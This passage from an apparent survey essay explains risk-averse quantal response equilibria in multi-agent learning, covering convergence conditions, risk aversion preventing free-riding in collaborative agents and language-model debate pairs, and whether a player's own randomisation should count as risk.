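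*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives a learning rule that provably converges to a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in such games. The rule estimates how good each combination of actions is in each situation. It repeatedly solves the game formed by these estimates and uses the solution to update them. With enough noise and a suitable risk measure, each of these games has exactly one equilibrium, and a small change in the estimates moves it only a little. Neither property is guaranteed for Nash equilibria.

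Convergence also requires a discount factor no larger than

α / (α + 2L(√m + √n)),

where m and n are the numbers of actions, α measures how strongly the noise and risk terms hold the equilibrium in place, and L measures how quickly the adversary's charge can change. If α and L are equal and each player has two actions, the limit is 0.15. A reward two steps ahead then counts for only 2% of its value, so the guarantee covers very short-sighted players unless α is much larger than L.

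Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, removed the need to solve a game at every update. An actor-critic method adjusts a strategy (the actor) and an estimate of future rewards (the critic) at the same time. Most such methods adjust the critic faster, but Zhang and Mazumdar adjust the actor faster, so that it stays close to the equilibrium of the current estimates while those estimates slowly improve.

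They also weakened the condition on risk aversion and noise to

16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

Players with ε = 0.1 now need τ above 2.5 instead of at least 10. A player at the new limit is still very cautious, valuing an even chance of 2 or nothing at 0.27. The proof for exponential utility also still needs a limit on the discount factor.

In a simulated game of tag, agents trained with this method earned 36.7 on average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A common risk-neutral method earned 35.5, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The difference in averages is too small to mean much with so few runs, but the first method's results were more consistent. Zhang and Mazumdar note that some of their experiments do not meet the condition in their theorem, so those results support the method but do not test the theorem.

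### Partners who do their share

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, found that caution about other players can make agents more cooperative rather than less, because a risk-averse agent does not rely on its partner to do all the work.

Suppose two agents each get 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent who works loses 0.4. If one agent's partner works with probability 0.9, staying idle earns 0.9 on average and working earns a certain 0.6, so a risk-neutral agent stays idle. For an agent with exponential utility and τ = 10, staying idle is worth only 0.23, so that agent works.

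Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric two-player games with a shared reward and private costs. If τ is above C/δ², where C depends on the game and the noise, then the two players' average costs differ by at most δ in every risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

Risk aversion can even make both agents better off by the risk-neutral standard. In another of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target one metre away, and each wants it to land close but dislikes effort. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the push, so the object stops a third of a metre short. Each would be better off if both supplied 0.4. With the same τ and ε for both robots, each supplies

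1 / (3 − τε/2),

which equals 0.4 when τε = 1. More caution than that makes both robots push too hard, and once τε exceeds 1.71 they are worse off than risk-neutral robots.

To train larger systems, Qu and colleagues give each agent an imaginary partner that tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. In a simulated kitchen, agents shared rewards for moving an onion into a pot, but each was penalized for its own movements. In all 30 training runs with a standard method, one agent learned to stand still while the other did the work. When Qu and colleagues paired two of the idle agents from different runs, they failed at the task. The risk-averse agents trained with imaginary partners both worked, earned more reward, and did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with those from training.

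Risk-averse training also helped small language models trained to solve school mathematics problems by debating in pairs. In the test, each pair combined models of different sizes that had not trained together, and a problem counted as solved only if both gave the correct answer. Risk-averse training raised the share of problems solved in all six pairings, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in five of them and from 71.0% to 84.8% in the sixth. When one model began with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, the pair more often ended up agreeing on the right one.

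These are the most practical results so far for this kind of risk aversion, but they have two limitations. The error margins for the debates come from repeating the test, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. Qu and colleagues also set ε to 0 for the debates, which makes the product ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ zero, so the conditions for guaranteed convergence do not hold. We therefore cannot use the existing theorems to explain why the method worked there.

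### Does a player's own randomness count as risk?

Mazumdar and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out a player's own randomness. Engineers who design cautious control systems usually leave it out, and an equilibrium may not exist if it is included. A theorist who needs an equilibrium may accept the second reason, but it doesn't give Row a reason to ignore a risk Row will bear.

For the action-dependent evaluation, a better reason is that the player's uncertainty about the draw ends before the action begins. Once Row has drawn Top, the only remaining risk comes from Column. Row also loses very little by ignoring the draw. If the penalty covered Row's own draw too, Row would gain only 0.0016 by switching from the mixture to a single action at the penny game's equilibrium probabilities. The equilibrium in beliefs has the same probabilities, so anyone who objects to exempting the player's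 own draw can keep the prediction and assume that nobody randomises.

The aggregate evaluation is harder to defend for a single play. In its equilibrium of the penny game, Row plays Top with probability 1/3 and values this strategy at 0.667. If the draw selects Top, Row has a reason to ignore it, because Top is then worth 0.444 and Bottom 0.611. Committing to the draw doesn't solve the problem, because the whole lottery is worth only 0.556 when all its variance is penalized. By this standard, Row would do better to play Bottom without drawing, which is worth 0.611.

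The aggregate evaluation is accurate when a player's own draws average out, as when a company divides its output between two markets. Suppose Row plays 900 penny games at once, and Column makes a single choice that applies to all of them. If Row plays Top in 300 games and Bottom in 600, Row wins exactly 600 whatever Column does.

Another defence, based on the adversary, applies even to a single play. Row may trust a fair die completely but have only an estimate of Column's probabilities. The charge D then measures how far that estimate could plausibly be wrong. On this view, Row is guarding against mistakes about Column, so "risk aversion" is a misleading name. The aggregate version is appropriate when Column cannot see Row's draw, as in the penny game, and the action-dependent version when Row fears that Column might learn it.

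This defence fits the research on collaborating agents well, since their designers want them to cope with partners who behave unexpectedly. It fits self-driving cars less well, because a passenger cares how likely a crash is, not whether the car's own random choice or another driver's caused it. A designer who wants to protect passengers could train the car with an exempting rule, but should then measure its safety with all the randomness included.
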